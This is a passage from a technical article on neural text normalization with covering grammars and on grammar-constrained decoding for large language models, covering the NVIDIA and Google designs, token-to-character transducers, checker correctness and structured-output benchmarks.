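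A better network does not remove these errors either. In *Transformer-based Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, Ro, Stahlberg and colleagues (2022) replaced parts of the 2019 network with transformers. Their best version used BERT, a transformer Google had already trained on large amounts of text. It got 1.42% of sentences wrong on the standard English test, compared with 1.99% for their copy of the 2019 network. They report no results with a covering grammar.

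Some of the remaining errors were as strange as before. The older network read the fraction in "7/8 inch" as "one dollar", and the BERT version read it as "five eighth". Both turned "ideologue" into "homolog", possibly because the training data changes British spellings such as "analogue" to "analog". A grammar for fractions could have prevented the fraction errors, but not the error with "ideologue", an ordinary word that the networks should have left unchanged. Ro and colleagues conclude that new architectures, pre-training and more labelled data will not completely solve the problem. Four years later, *THA* (2026), a paper on text normalization for Khmer, still lists covering grammars as one of two ways to keep a neural system from making unacceptable errors.

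## NVIDIA's 2022 system, in which the grammar proposes and a language model chooses

In Google's systems, the network writes the output and the grammar restricts it. Bakhturina and colleagues at NVIDIA reversed the roles. Their grammar lists the readings of a whole sentence, and a language model picks one without adding any words.

In Sproat and Jaitly's first design, a network proposed the readings, and the language model sometimes chose one that was fluent but wrong. A grammar never produces "twenty kilograms" as a reading of "20 s", so the language model only has to choose between readings that context can distinguish.

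This arrangement also needs no pairs of written and spoken text. The grammar encodes what "6ft" means, and a language model can learn from ordinary text which sentences are plausible. Bakhturina and colleagues used language models that others had already trained.

### Four readings of "1/4"

NVIDIA started from its existing grammar, which is deterministic, meaning it gives one reading per input and ignores context. It correctly converts "1/4" to "one quarter" in "She cuts 1/4 of the pie", but it does the same in "The train leaves on 1/4", where that reading is wrong. The extended grammar gives several readings but leaves out those that differ only in wording, so it includes "January fourth" but not "the fourth of January".

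Each reading has a weight. The grammar adds 100 for every word it leaves unchanged, 2 for every punctuation mark it leaves unchanged, and between 1 and 1.01 for every expression it converts. "The train leaves on 1/4" has four ordinary words, which add 400 to every reading:

| Reading of "1/4" | Weight of the reading | Weight of the sentence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January fourth | 1 | 401 | yes |
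| one quarter | 1 | 401 | yes |
| one divided by four | 1 | 401 | yes |
| one/four | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 404 | no |

The last reading converts the two digits separately and leaves the slash, which a voice can't pronounce. To remove such readings, the program drops every sentence whose weight is more than 0.2 above the lowest, which here means above 401.2.

The figure of 0.2 comes from assuming that a sentence contains at most 20 expressions to convert. The weight of a converted expression varies by at most 0.01, so the weights of two complete readings differ by at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. A single leftover slash adds far more than that, so the weights separate complete readings from incomplete ones. The language model then chooses among the complete readings.

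Because the cut-off depends on the lowest weight, an incomplete reading survives when the grammar has nothing better. A word also can't stay unchanged if the grammar has any rule for converting it, because leaving it alone gives a weight about 99 higher. For example, a careless rule that expanded every "in" to "inches" would remove the preposition from every candidate.

### How the language model scores a reading

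The best results came from BERT, a masked language model trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. To score a sentence, the program hides one token at a time, looks up the probability that BERT gives to the hidden token, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities.

The table shows the calculation for two of the readings, using invented probabilities and treating each word as one token. As before, the cost is the negative logarithm of the probability, so lower is better.

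| Hidden word | Probability with "January fourth" | Cost | Probability with "one quarter" | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| train | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| leaves | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| on | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| January / one | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| fourth / quarter | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Average | | **1.39** | | 2.02 |

"January fourth" wins partly because it fits the words that both sentences share, such as "on", which is likely before a date and unlikely before "one quarter". Averaging keeps longer readings, such as "one divided by four", from losing just because they have more words.

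If a sentence contains several expressions, a wrong reading of one could distort the scores of the others. In "What's 1/2 cup plus 2/3 cup?", the program therefore scores the readings of "1/2" with "2/3" hidden, then the readings of "2/3" with "1/2" hidden, and averages the two results.

The number of candidate sentences grows quickly. Three expressions with four readings each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sentences. Gupta and Latorre (2024), in *Positional Description for Numerical Normalization*, object that generating and ranking all the combinations is too slow when a voice has to respond, though they consider the method very useful for preparing data in advance. Some of this work seems avoidable. The program scores each expression with the others hidden, so the best combination consists of the best reading of each expression, and 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 scores would be enough to find it. The paper doesn't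 specify whether the program takes this shortcut.

When a recording of the text exists, it can replace the language model. NVIDIA uses this method to prepare data for training speech systems. For "627", the grammar lists "six two seven", "six twenty seven" and other readings, and the program keeps the one closest to a speech recognizer's transcript of the recording.

### Accuracy on three test sets

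Bakhturina and colleagues compared their system with the deterministic grammar and with Duplex, a neural system without a grammar. *A Unified Transformer-based Framework for Duplex Text Normalization* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Duplex, in which one transformer marks the expressions that need conversion and a second rewrites them.

The three test sets were:

- EngConf, 231 ambiguous sentences that Bakhturina and colleagues collected themselves.
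- GoogleTN, the standard English test text with Kestrel's labels.
- LibriTTS, sentences from audiobooks whose spoken form differs from the written one.

Equivalent readings, such as "November fifth" and "the fifth of November", count as correct. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system got right. The number of wrong sentences, in parentheses, is calculated from that percentage.

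| Test set | Sentences | Grammar alone | Duplex | Grammar and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngConf | 231 | 68.83% (72) | 55.41% (103) | **94.37%** (13) |
| GoogleTN | 7,551 | 97.29% (205) | **99.07%** (70) | 97.79% (167) |
| LibriTTS | 7,677 | 98.65% (104) | 90.40% (737) | **99.01%** (76) |

The language model made a large difference on the ambiguous sentences and a small one elsewhere, because most text contains few ambiguous expressions like "1/4". On EngConf, the method resolved the kind of ambiguity it was built for, but the set is small and contains only such cases.

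On GoogleTN, Duplex made fewer than half as many errors as the combined system. It had trained on 800,000 sentences from the same collection, so it had learned both the formats that occur in Wikipedia and how Kestrel converts them to words. On the audiobooks, where neither advantage applied, it made almost ten times as many errors as the combined system. Bakhturina and colleagues attribute part of the gap on GoogleTN to unusual formats that their grammar lacked.

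These scores don't show which system makes fewer unrecoverable errors. Lai and colleagues checked Duplex's mistakes on the GoogleTN sentences by hand, using an earlier and stricter count. Of 124 wrong sentences, only 11 had unrecoverable errors, seven of them in web addresses and three in numbers. In one of those three, Duplex read 10667370 as "one million sixty six thousand seven hundred seventy". Bakhturina and colleagues give no such count for their own system, and they base their claim that it prevents unrecoverable errors on its design and on examples.

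Accuracy also depended on the choice of language model. On EngConf, BERT and two similar masked models got between 92.6% and 94.4% of sentences right, a difference of only four sentences. Two models that predict each word from the preceding ones, OpenAI's original GPT and a small version of GPT-2, reached 88.3% and 82.7%.

### Errors the grammar rules out and errors it allows

Bakhturina and colleagues list typical errors of each system:

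| Type of error | Input | Grammar alone | Duplex | Grammar and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 10001 | not affected | one hundred thousand one | not affected |
| Invented output | Mrs. Pegler | not affected | m r e Pegler | not affected |
| Omission | CB 10 1 SD | not affected | c b one one s d | not affected |
| Unknown format | 75F | seventy five F | seventy five degrees | seventy five F |
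| Ambiguity | leaves on 1/4 | one quarter | one quarter | January fourth |
| Web address | WeAreSC.com | letter by letter | We Are esc dot com | we are sc dot com |

NVIDIA's system differs from a filtered decoder mainly in how it handles words the grammar doesn't cover. Google's decoder lets the network write freely there, while NVIDIA's system leaves a word unchanged if no rule converts it. This protects ordinary words without a rule for each of them, which a filter cannot do.

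The drawback is that the system cannot make up for gaps in the grammar. A network trained on enough temperatures might read "75F" correctly without a rule, but NVIDIA's system can only pass on the "F" unchanged, which the listener will probably understand. A gap can cause a serious error when the grammar includes some readings of an expression but not the right one. For example, the readings of "1/4" above are American. If a British writer means the first of April, the correct date is not on the list, and the system may well announce the train for January.

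The language model can also choose the wrong reading when the list includes the right one. It sometimes ranks "Henry three" above "Henry the third", and it does not reliably choose between "nineteen seventy" and "one thousand nine hundred seventy" for a year of birth. Bakhturina and colleagues explain that these models were trained on written text, where people put "Henry III" and "1970", so the training data contained few of the spoken forms the models must compare.

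Without a language model, grammar writers have to anticipate the context. The Khmer system *THA* reads a hyphen between two numbers as "against" if it finds a sports keyword in the line or team names on both sides, and as "to" in a range. Each such ambiguity needs its own rule, whereas a language model handles many of them without one. But the language model has to be trained on the language, and the grammar has to list several readings instead of one. NVIDIA's documentation, *Text (Inverse) Normalization*, lists the context-aware version only for English and the deterministic grammars for more than a dozen other languages.

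### An earlier version without a neural network

In 2016, Wu and colleagues ranked a grammar's candidates for text normalization with a simpler language model than NVIDIA's. That work appeared at a conference in 2017 under the names of Ng, Gorman and Sproat. NVIDIA added a pretrained neural model, although Bakhturina and colleagues believed they were also the first to combine a transducer and a language model in this way for text normalization.

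The 2016 language model was a trigram model, which estimates the probability of a word from the two words before it. Wu and colleagues used it only as a baseline and credited the approach to a 2001 paper by Sproat and others. With the hand-built grammars, the trigram model had an error rate of 10.0% in English and 22.3% in Russian on the words that came from normalization.

Their better method was a maximum entropy ranker. It scores each candidate by adding up learned weights for its features, such as whether a certain word appears in the candidate and a certain written word appears nearby. It reduced the error rate by a quarter in English and a third in Russian, but it needed training on hundreds of thousands of sentences in both written and spoken form.

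Wu and colleagues also trained a ranking model on spoken text alone. They ran the grammar backwards to find the written forms a phrase might have come from, then forwards to get the competing readings. "One twenty", for example, could come from "120" or "1:20", which people might also read as "one hundred twenty" or "twenty past one". The model then learned to prefer the phrase the speaker had actually used. In English, its error rate was 8.8%, compared with 8.6% for the same kind of model trained on real pairs of written and spoken text. One of its typical mistakes was to read "+" as "and", because "and" is much more common than "plus".

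### From speech transcripts to written text

Speech recognition needs the opposite conversion, called inverse text normalization. A recognizer usually outputs words such as "one hundred twenty three dollars", but people want to read "$123". Unrecoverable errors matter just as much here, and developers have divided the work between networks and grammars in other ways.

*Neural Inverse Text Normalization* (Sunkara, Shivade and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from Amazon in which a neural network rewrites the whole sentence and a transducer then corrects common mistakes. The network also produces a confidence score, and the system can reject the network's output if the score is too low. On transcripts of broadcasts, the word error rate for dates and times was 5.0% with the transducer alone, 1.8% with the network alone and 1.6% with both. In the other categories, adding the transducer to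 the network also helped only slightly or not at all. The confidence check is a weaker safeguard than a grammar that lists every allowed output, because it can't catch a wrong number that has a high confidence score.

NVIDIA's Thutmose tagger (Antonova, Bakhturina and Ginsburg, 2022) restricts its output with a fixed list of replacements instead of a grammar. For each spoken word, a trained network either chooses a replacement from the list, which has 2,127 entries for English, or keeps or deletes the word. For "four hundred thousand fish", it replaces "four" with "4", "hundred" with "00" and "thousand" with ",000", and keeps "fish".

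The list limits which pieces the tagger can use, but not how it combines them. For example, the tagger wrote "twelve thousand seventy one" as "120071" because it combined pieces from two different ways of splitting 12071. On 17,242 Russian expressions, the tagger made 37 unrecoverable errors and Duplex made 45, a difference so small that it could be due to chance.

Live captions are harder, because the system has to convert the words before the speaker has finished the sentence. *Dynamic Context-Aware Streaming Pretrained Language Model For Inverse Text Normalization* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Vietnamese. The text arrives three to five words at a time. A network marks which words form a number, a date or a phone number, and a transducer converts the marked words. This takes about 7 milliseconds per group of words, compared with 48 for the speech recognition.

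Even a transducer that converts every number correctly depends on the network to mark the right words. In Vietnamese, "không" means both "zero" and "not". When a speaker gave a phone number and went on with "không biết" ("don't know"), a version of the system that couldn't look ahead added the "không" to the phone number as an extra 0. The final version, which looks one or two words ahead, got the sentence right.

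*Towards Efficient Simultaneous Inverse Text Normalization with Pretrained Text-to-Text Language Model* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transducer with a neural decoder. The network also marks the words to convert and copies the rest unchanged. On Vietnamese news text, its word error rate was 4.2%, compared with 8.3% for Ho and colleagues' design, which Hoang, Le and colleagues retrained on their own data and combined with their own transducer.

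The size of the gap probably depends as much on that transducer as on the method. Even when the test left out punctuation and capital letters, the hybrid had an error rate of 47% on the words that needed conversion, which included many foreign names that are hard to spell by rule. The neural decoder's error rate on the same words was 6.2%, but it can still invent a spelling, such as "Marid" for "Madrid". Hoang and colleagues plan to reduce such errors by connecting the decoder to a pronunciation dictionary.

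## Finite-state constraints on the tokens of large language models

Google's filters work because the network outputs whole words, which can also serve as the labels in the lattice. A large language model builds text from tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word or a run of punctuation marks. These differ from the tokens of text normalization, which are words or whole expressions. An algorithm picks the model's vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, from statistics of ordinary text, without regard to any grammar.

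### Tokens that cross grammatical boundaries

Koo and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with the function call `foo(x="bar")`. A grammar for such calls divides it into a function name, two brackets, an argument name, an equals sign and a quoted string. A language model may have a single token `x="`, which covers the argument name, the equals sign and the string's opening quotation mark. It may also split `bar` into `ba` and `r`.

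A simple remedy is to forbid every token that crosses a boundary in the grammar, but this can change which output wins. In Koo and colleagues' example, a model can produce two calls, each of which has two possible spellings in tokens:

| Tokens | Text | Score | Respects the grammar's boundaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fo` `o(1` `2` `3)` | foo(123) | 0.4 | no |
| `bar` `(` `456` `)` | bar(456) | 0.3 | yes |
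| `foo` `(` `123` `)` | foo(123) | 0.2 | yes |
| `ba` `r(4` `5` `6)` | bar(456) | 0.1 | no |

If the model can use any spelling, the output is foo(123), with a score of 0.4. The two spellings of foo(123) total 0.6, compared with 0.4 for bar(456). If the constraint removes the first and last rows, the output is bar(456), even though both calls are grammatical and foo(123) has the higher total. Koo and colleagues reported in 2024 that Outlines, a widely used program for constrained generation, had this restriction when it worked with full grammars.

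### A transducer from tokens to characters

Koo and colleagues' solution is a transducer that turns tokens back into characters. Their example vocabulary has five tokens: f, oo, foo, for and food. State 0 is the start state and the only final state. Each token gets a loop that leaves state 0, outputs the token's characters one by one and returns to state 0. Only the last arrow of a loop reads the token, and the arrows before it have the empty label ε as their input. Tokens with the same first letters can share arrows, which reduces the total from 13 to nine:

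| Arrow | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | f | f |
| 0 → 1 | ε | o |
| 1 → 0 | oo | o |
| 0 → 2 | ε | f |
| 2 → 3 | ε | o |
| 3 → 0 | foo | o |
| 3 → 0 | for | r |
| 3 → 4 | ε | o |
| 4 → 0 | food | d |

The token foo follows the arrows 0 → 2 → 3 → 0 and outputs "foo". The two tokens f and oo follow 0 → 0 → 1 → 0 and output the same string.

The constraint in this example is the regular expression `(foo)+d`. A regular expression is a compact notation for a set of strings, and standard algorithms convert it into a finite-state acceptor. The plus sign means "one or more times", so this one covers "food", "foofood", "foofoofood" and so on. Its acceptor reads single characters:

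```
A --f--> B --o--> C --o--> D --d--> E (final)
                           D --f--> B
```

Composing the two machines gives an acceptor that reads tokens. From state A, the token f leads to B, foo leads to D and food leads to E. The token for fails at its third character, where the acceptor needs an o, and oo fails at its first. The same check at the other states gives the full list of allowed tokens:

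| State | Example of the text so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| A | (nothing) | f, foo, food |
| B | f | oo |
| D | foo | f, foo, food |
| E | food | only the stop mark |

State C drops out, because no token ends there.

The regular expression accepts a single d after "foo", but this vocabulary has no token d. The output can end only with the token food, so a model that starts with the token foo can no longer produce "food" and has to write at least "foofood". Real vocabularies usually include single characters, which prevents this.

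At each step of generation, the program sets the model's scores to minus infinity for all tokens that have no arrow from the current state. The model then picks a token, and the program follows that token's arrow to the next state. Google's 2019 decoder follows a lattice in much the same way, but it needs a new lattice for every expression it reads, whereas a program can build the acceptor for a fixed format once and use it for every request.

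The format is most often JSON, which stores data as named fields with values. A schema lists the fields and the type of each value. Koo and colleagues tested two small Gemma models from Google on a set of difficult science questions, using a schema for the answers. All the answers fitted the schema with the constraint, compared with 9% from the smaller model and 65% from the larger one without it.

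A schema normally limits how deeply values can be nested, so a finite-state acceptor can enforce it. Programming languages allow brackets nested to any depth, so they need a machine with a stack. Koo and colleagues' transducer can be composed with either machine.

### Speed in 2024 and in 2026

In 2024, Outlines took tens of seconds to prepare a JSON constraint for a given vocabulary, while Koo and colleagues' system took a few milliseconds. Across five kinds of constraint, their system did this preparation 6,850 to 13,400 times as fast. They credit the speedup mainly to OpenFST, a heavily optimized library for finite-state machines, which they could use because they had expressed the whole task as operations on such machines. The time per generation step also fell, from tens of microseconds to a few, but both times are negligible next to the model's own computation. The faster preparation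 matters more because it lets a program build a constraint when a request arrives.

Long lists of allowed strings remained a problem. A hospital may want a model to choose one of the 74,719 codes in the American catalogue of diagnoses, or an assistant may need to pick one of several thousand software tools. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) report in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* that OpenAI limits such lists to 1,000 entries and that Google's Gemini fails at about 120.

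Xu and Bouyarmane store the list as a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a path. Before generation starts, their program works out the allowed tokens at every point in the tree, so each step only needs a lookup. They compared it with XGrammar and LLGuidance, two open-source programs that handle grammars of all kinds, using a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens:

| | Strings in the list | Trie | XGrammar | LLGuidance |
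|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 10 | 30 ms | 3 ms | 1 ms |
| | 1,000 | 33 ms | 75 ms | 3 ms |
| | 10,000 | 40 ms | 239 ms | 24 ms |
| Finding the allowed tokens, per step | 10 | 0.65 µs | 9.5 µs | 121 µs |
| | 1,000 | 0.65 µs | 5.8 µs | 85 µs |
| | 10,000 | 0.65 µs | 5.9 µs | 141 µs |

LLGuidance has the shortest preparation time, which suits a list that changes with every request. The time per step matters more on a busy server, where the model processes many requests together but the program has to find the allowed tokens for each one separately. With 256 simultaneous requests and a list of 1,000 strings, the server completed 219 requests per second with the trie and 7.5 with XGrammar. With one request at a time, the rates were 4.4 and 2.9. Much of the gap at 256 requests comes from the serving software, which uses a slower method for XGrammar.

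Full grammars are harder to enforce, because whether a token is allowed can depend on everything on the parser's stack. A closing bracket, for example, is allowed only if a matching one is open. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that the stacks that permit a given token form a regular language, so a finite-state acceptor can recognize them. Their program combines the acceptors for all tokens into one, which reads the stack once at each step and returns all the allowed tokens.

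The table gives their results with the vocabulary of Llama 3, which has about 128,000 tokens. LLGuidance was the fastest of the existing programs they tested.

| Grammar | LLGuidance, per step | Li and colleagues, per step | Their preparation time | Memory for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON schemas (average) | 73 µs | 2.3 µs | 28 seconds | 3 GiB |
| Java | 1,352 µs | 2.4 µs | 8 minutes | 41 GiB |
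| SQL (database queries) | 826 µs | 2.6 µs | 78 minutes | 255 GiB |

The long preparation is acceptable for a programming language because its grammar rarely changes and one group can do the work and share the result. For a new JSON schema, the method saves time only after about 25 seconds of generation with a small model. So by 2026 a constraint's overhead per use depended mostly on how often a developer would reuse it.

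### Sound and complete checkers

These programs take many shortcuts to save time, and a shortcut can introduce errors. To say what counts as an error, we need a definition of what the program should do. The part that decides whether a token is allowed is called a checker. Let L be the set of texts that the grammar accepts, w the tokens so far, and text(w) the characters they spell. The sequence w is viable if some continuation u leads to an accepted text:

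```
w is viable   if   text(w u) is in L for some token sequence u
```

A checker is sound if every token it allows after a viable sequence keeps the sequence viable. It is complete if it allows every token that keeps the sequence viable. Neither property alone makes a checker useful, since a checker that allowed every token would be complete and one that forbade every token would be sound.

An unsound checker can let the model write text that no continuation can make valid, while an incomplete one blocks valid outputs, for example by forbidding `o(1` in `foo(123)`. Incompleteness is easy to overlook because every output still has the right format. Li and colleagues tested for it by running real, valid texts through each program. Most programs accepted more than 99% of the samples, but Formatron accepted only about 67% of the SQL queries. It rejected queries that gave a column a new name,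 an ordinary feature of SQL.

Tests like this can find errors but cannot show that none remain. In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, a conference paper released in November 2026, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027) give a proof for a checker called GreatGramma. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They believe it is the first such proof for a complete checker of this kind.

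GreatGramma works in two stages. A lexer groups characters into units such as numbers and brackets, and a parser with a stack decides whether the sequence of units fits the grammar. Bhat and colleagues use a grammar for sums such as "1+2" and "(1+2)+3" as an example. After "1", the number may not be finished, since the next token might be another digit. The token "+" would end the number and start a new unit, and GreatGramma allows it because the parser accepts a number followed by a plus sign. The token ")" would also end the number, but GreatGramma forbids it here because no bracket is open. It would allow ")" after "(1".

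A text can continue in infinitely many ways, so GreatGramma prepares a finite table. For each lexer state and token, the table lists the units that the token would complete, plus one unit that could come next. GreatGramma sorts these short sequences into those that the parser always accepts, those that it never accepts and those whose acceptance depends on the stack. During generation, it needs to check only the last group.

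The theorem says that after any viable sequence, the checker allows a token exactly when some continuation leads to an accepted text, and allows the stop mark exactly when the text is already complete. It holds for every grammar and vocabulary that meet these conditions:

- Every single character is also a token, and no token is empty.
- The lexer has no empty units.
- Neither the lexer nor the parser has dead ends.
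- Some whitespace character, such as a line break, always ends the current unit, and the parser ignores it.

Google's 2016 filter also needed a lattice without dead ends. The whitespace condition means GreatGramma needs to look only one unit ahead, because a space can always come next and any new unit can start after it. Python and the data format YAML may not meet this condition, since indentation has meaning in both.

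The condition on characters can also fail in practice. Li and colleagues reused GreatGramma's lexer and found that it rejected some valid texts. One cause was that some vocabularies split a single character, such as a rare symbol, across several tokens. The lexer requires every character to lie within one token, and the proof does not cover vocabularies that split characters.

Bhat and colleagues checked all the conditions for a small JSON-like grammar. Anyone who wants the guarantee for another grammar has to prove the conditions for that grammar. The theorem also takes the lexer and parser as given, so it does not cover mistakes in generating them from a written grammar. The verified program is designed for a simple proof rather than speed, and one preparation step can take exponential time, so it does not replace the faster versions.

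### The bug in the stop rule

While working on the proof, Bhat and colleagues found an error in the published design of GreatGramma's lexer. The lexer could accept the stop mark in the middle of a unit.

Their example is a unit defined by the regular expression `(ab)*a`. The star means "any number of times, including zero", so the valid units are "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. The acceptor needs only two states:

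```
q0 --a--> q1 (final)
q1 --b--> q0
```

A text may be empty, so the lexer must accept the stop mark before it has read anything. The published design added an arrow for the stop mark at the start state, q0. But the acceptor returns to q0 after reading "ab", so the lexer also accepts the stop mark there, although "ab" still needs another a to be a valid unit.

The faulty lexer also passes the stop mark to the parser without reporting the unfinished "ab", so the parser does not detect the error if the units before "ab" already form a complete text. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by giving the lexer a separate start state, which it leaves at the first character and cannot reach again by reading more characters. The lexer accepts the stop mark only in this state or at the end of a complete unit.

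The bug is to treat a valid beginning as a complete output. For example, "ab" is a valid beginning because "aba" is valid, but the output can't end at "ab". Google's 2016 filter had the same problem with "five" as a reading of "£5". A sound and complete checker prevents this the way Google's 2019 decoder did, by applying a stricter test to the stop token than to other tokens.

Even a correct checker can't ensure that the model finishes its output. Most programs cut off generation after a fixed number of tokens. If a long JSON object hits that limit, the output is a valid beginning but lacks its closing brackets, so a JSON parser will reject it.

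### "days": 3 and "days": 30

Bhat and colleagues introduce the topic with a request for a JSON object with a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. Their grammar requires text for the city, a number for the days, and C or F for the unit. If a user asks for a three-day forecast for Paris, the grammar accepts `"days":3` but also `"days":30`, because its author wrote it without knowing what any user would ask for.

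A lattice for text normalization depends on the input. For "3" it contains "three" but not "thirty", so the decoder cannot produce the wrong number. In theory, a program could also write a new token grammar for each request, and the GreatGramma theorem would apply to any grammar that met its conditions. The difficulty is knowing what each grammar should allow. The readings of "3" follow from a few rules, but if the user asks for a forecast "for the long weekend", the grammar writer would have to work out the number of days, just as the model would.

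For some tasks, a constraint can exclude some wrong values. Koo and colleagues' system includes a constraint that accepts only strings copied from a given text, such as the user's message. If the message contains "3" and no other digits, the constraint rejects "30". But if the message contains "30", the constraint also accepts "3", because "3" is part of "30". If the user wants a three-day forecast from June 30, the constraint therefore accepts both numbers, and the model can still output the wrong one.

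Lists of allowed values can also depend on the request, for example when a search first selects the tools that might be relevant. Like a lattice, such a list can leave out the right answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) warns that a list of tool names is most likely to remove the option of using no tool. A model that should decline then has to call one. Required fields carry a similar risk. *ExtractBench* (2026) points out that an unconstrained model can skip a field or leave it empty when it runs into difficulty, while a strict schema may force it to write a value. Grammar writers can avoid both problems by including "none" among the options.

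### Valid outputs with wrong values

The errors a schema prevents depend on what it specifies. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. The constraint raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 79% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. It also corrected some content. Two models had written a price in quotation marks, as "4.98", where the schema required a number. With the constraint, they wrote it without quotation marks, and the price was right.

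Another task called for two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema required at least one action. A schema that required two would have forced the model to add another, but whoever wrote it would have had to know that this request needed two. A slightly larger model produced both actions under the constraint, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

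Ahn, Son and Yu (2026), in *STAGE*, ran a larger test in which they could check every value. They began with spreadsheets, had language models write reports around the tables, and asked a model to extract the data from each report as JSON. A program had already checked the correct answers against the spreadsheets. The test has 851 reports, and the objects in the full collection contain 95 values on average. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba:

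| Version of Qwen3-4B | Outputs that fit the schema | Correct values | Entirely correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.2% | 68.8% | 38.0% |
| Effect of adding the grammar | +3.1 points | −2.2 points | −4.1 points |
| After training on similar examples | 98.2% | 90.7% | 74.3% |

With the grammar, more outputs fit the schema, but their values were no more accurate. Ahn and colleagues explain that a constraint can only remove tokens and can't supply a value the model hasn't learned. Masking also changes the probabilities of the remaining tokens, which may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. Training improved both format and values but required 18,560 examples.

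Only about 95% of the constrained outputs fitted the schema, even though XGrammar is supposed to guarantee the format and the test left out 53 schemas that it could not process. The paper doesn't explain the failures, but some outputs may have reached the length limit before they were complete.

Larger models have the same gap between format and content. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the correct one. The texts were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents that software had converted to text, and transcripts of meetings. The table shows the model with the most correct values for each source:

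| Source | Number of tasks | Best model | Outputs that fit the schema | Correct values | Entirely correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Scanned documents | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | under 1% |

On the Wikipedia passages, 99.9% of GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema, but 82.5% of its values were correct. Singh and colleagues count every value as wrong if the output doesn't fit the schema, but this explains little of the gap.

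One of the errors is the same kind as writing "thirty five kilometers" for "45 km". People in a meeting gave their target market's age range as 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35". The value has the right type and looks plausible, so nobody could detect the error without checking the transcript.

The scoring is strict, which makes the models look worse than they are. "USA" counts as wrong if the answer is "United States", and a list counts as wrong if its items are in a different order. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for shared words, raises the best score on meetings from 23.7% to 46.4%. Singh and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could and tested models available by April 2026, so current systems may do considerably better. The researchers work for a company whose own model is in the ranking, although that model did not come first for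 any of the three sources.

In the main test, the models saw the schema but did not have to follow it. Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting tasks on three models with the providers' own enforcement switched on. The share of correct values rose by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and fell by 0.7 points for GPT-5.4. With only 115 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance.

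Requests to other software show the same limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured whether models called the right function with the right arguments. The Llama and Mistral models already produced a valid format every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. When a model often gets the format wrong, a constraint can help a great deal and still leave most answers wrong. Xu and Bouyarmane had a small Qwen model sort customers' banking questions into 76 categories. Without a constraint, 6.6% of its answers were valid category names and 4.8% were correct. With the trie, every answer was valid and 24.8% were correct.

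## How masking changes what a language model says

Ahn and colleagues found fewer correct values with a grammar than without one, even though a grammar removes only invalid tokens. This can happen because the mask keeps every token that can still lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to reach that output.

Suppose a model can begin an output with token A or token B. It gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Without masking, only 1% of the outputs that begin with A would be valid, but all of those that begin with B would be.

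| First token | Probability | Valid continuations | Probability of starting this way and ending validly | Share of valid outputs | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 92% | 10% |

Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask allows both, and the model picks A 90% of the time. After A, the mask forces the model into one of the rare valid continuations. If the model generated text without the mask and a program discarded every invalid output, 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, of the remaining outputs would start with A and about 92% with B. These are the model's own probabilities for the first token, given that the output is valid.

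Throwing away invalid outputs and trying again is called rejection sampling. It gives exactly the right probabilities, but in this example it takes about nine attempts per valid output. It can take far too many attempts when the format is strict and the model rarely follows it by chance.

Masking does little harm when the allowed tokens are about equally likely to lead to valid output. If 95% of the continuations after A were valid, the correct share for A would be 89.5%, almost the same as the 90% that masking gives. Masking therefore does little harm to a model that already tends to follow the format.

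The same mask works with sampling, greedy search and beam search, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out. Greedy search always starts with A here. Beam search can do better because it compares outputs by their full probability, which is also how Google's 2019 decoder ranked the readings of "123" correctly. But it has to keep B long enough. Suppose that after A the model gives 0.5 each to two allowed tokens, C and D, and that the grammar rules out the likely tokens only at the third step:

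| Partial output | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C … | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| A D … | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| B … | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A beam of width 2 drops B at the second step, one step before B would have moved far ahead. A beam of width 3 would have kept it. In a long output, the trouble after A may appear hundreds of tokens later, and no practical beam is wide enough to keep B until then.

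### The string 00000

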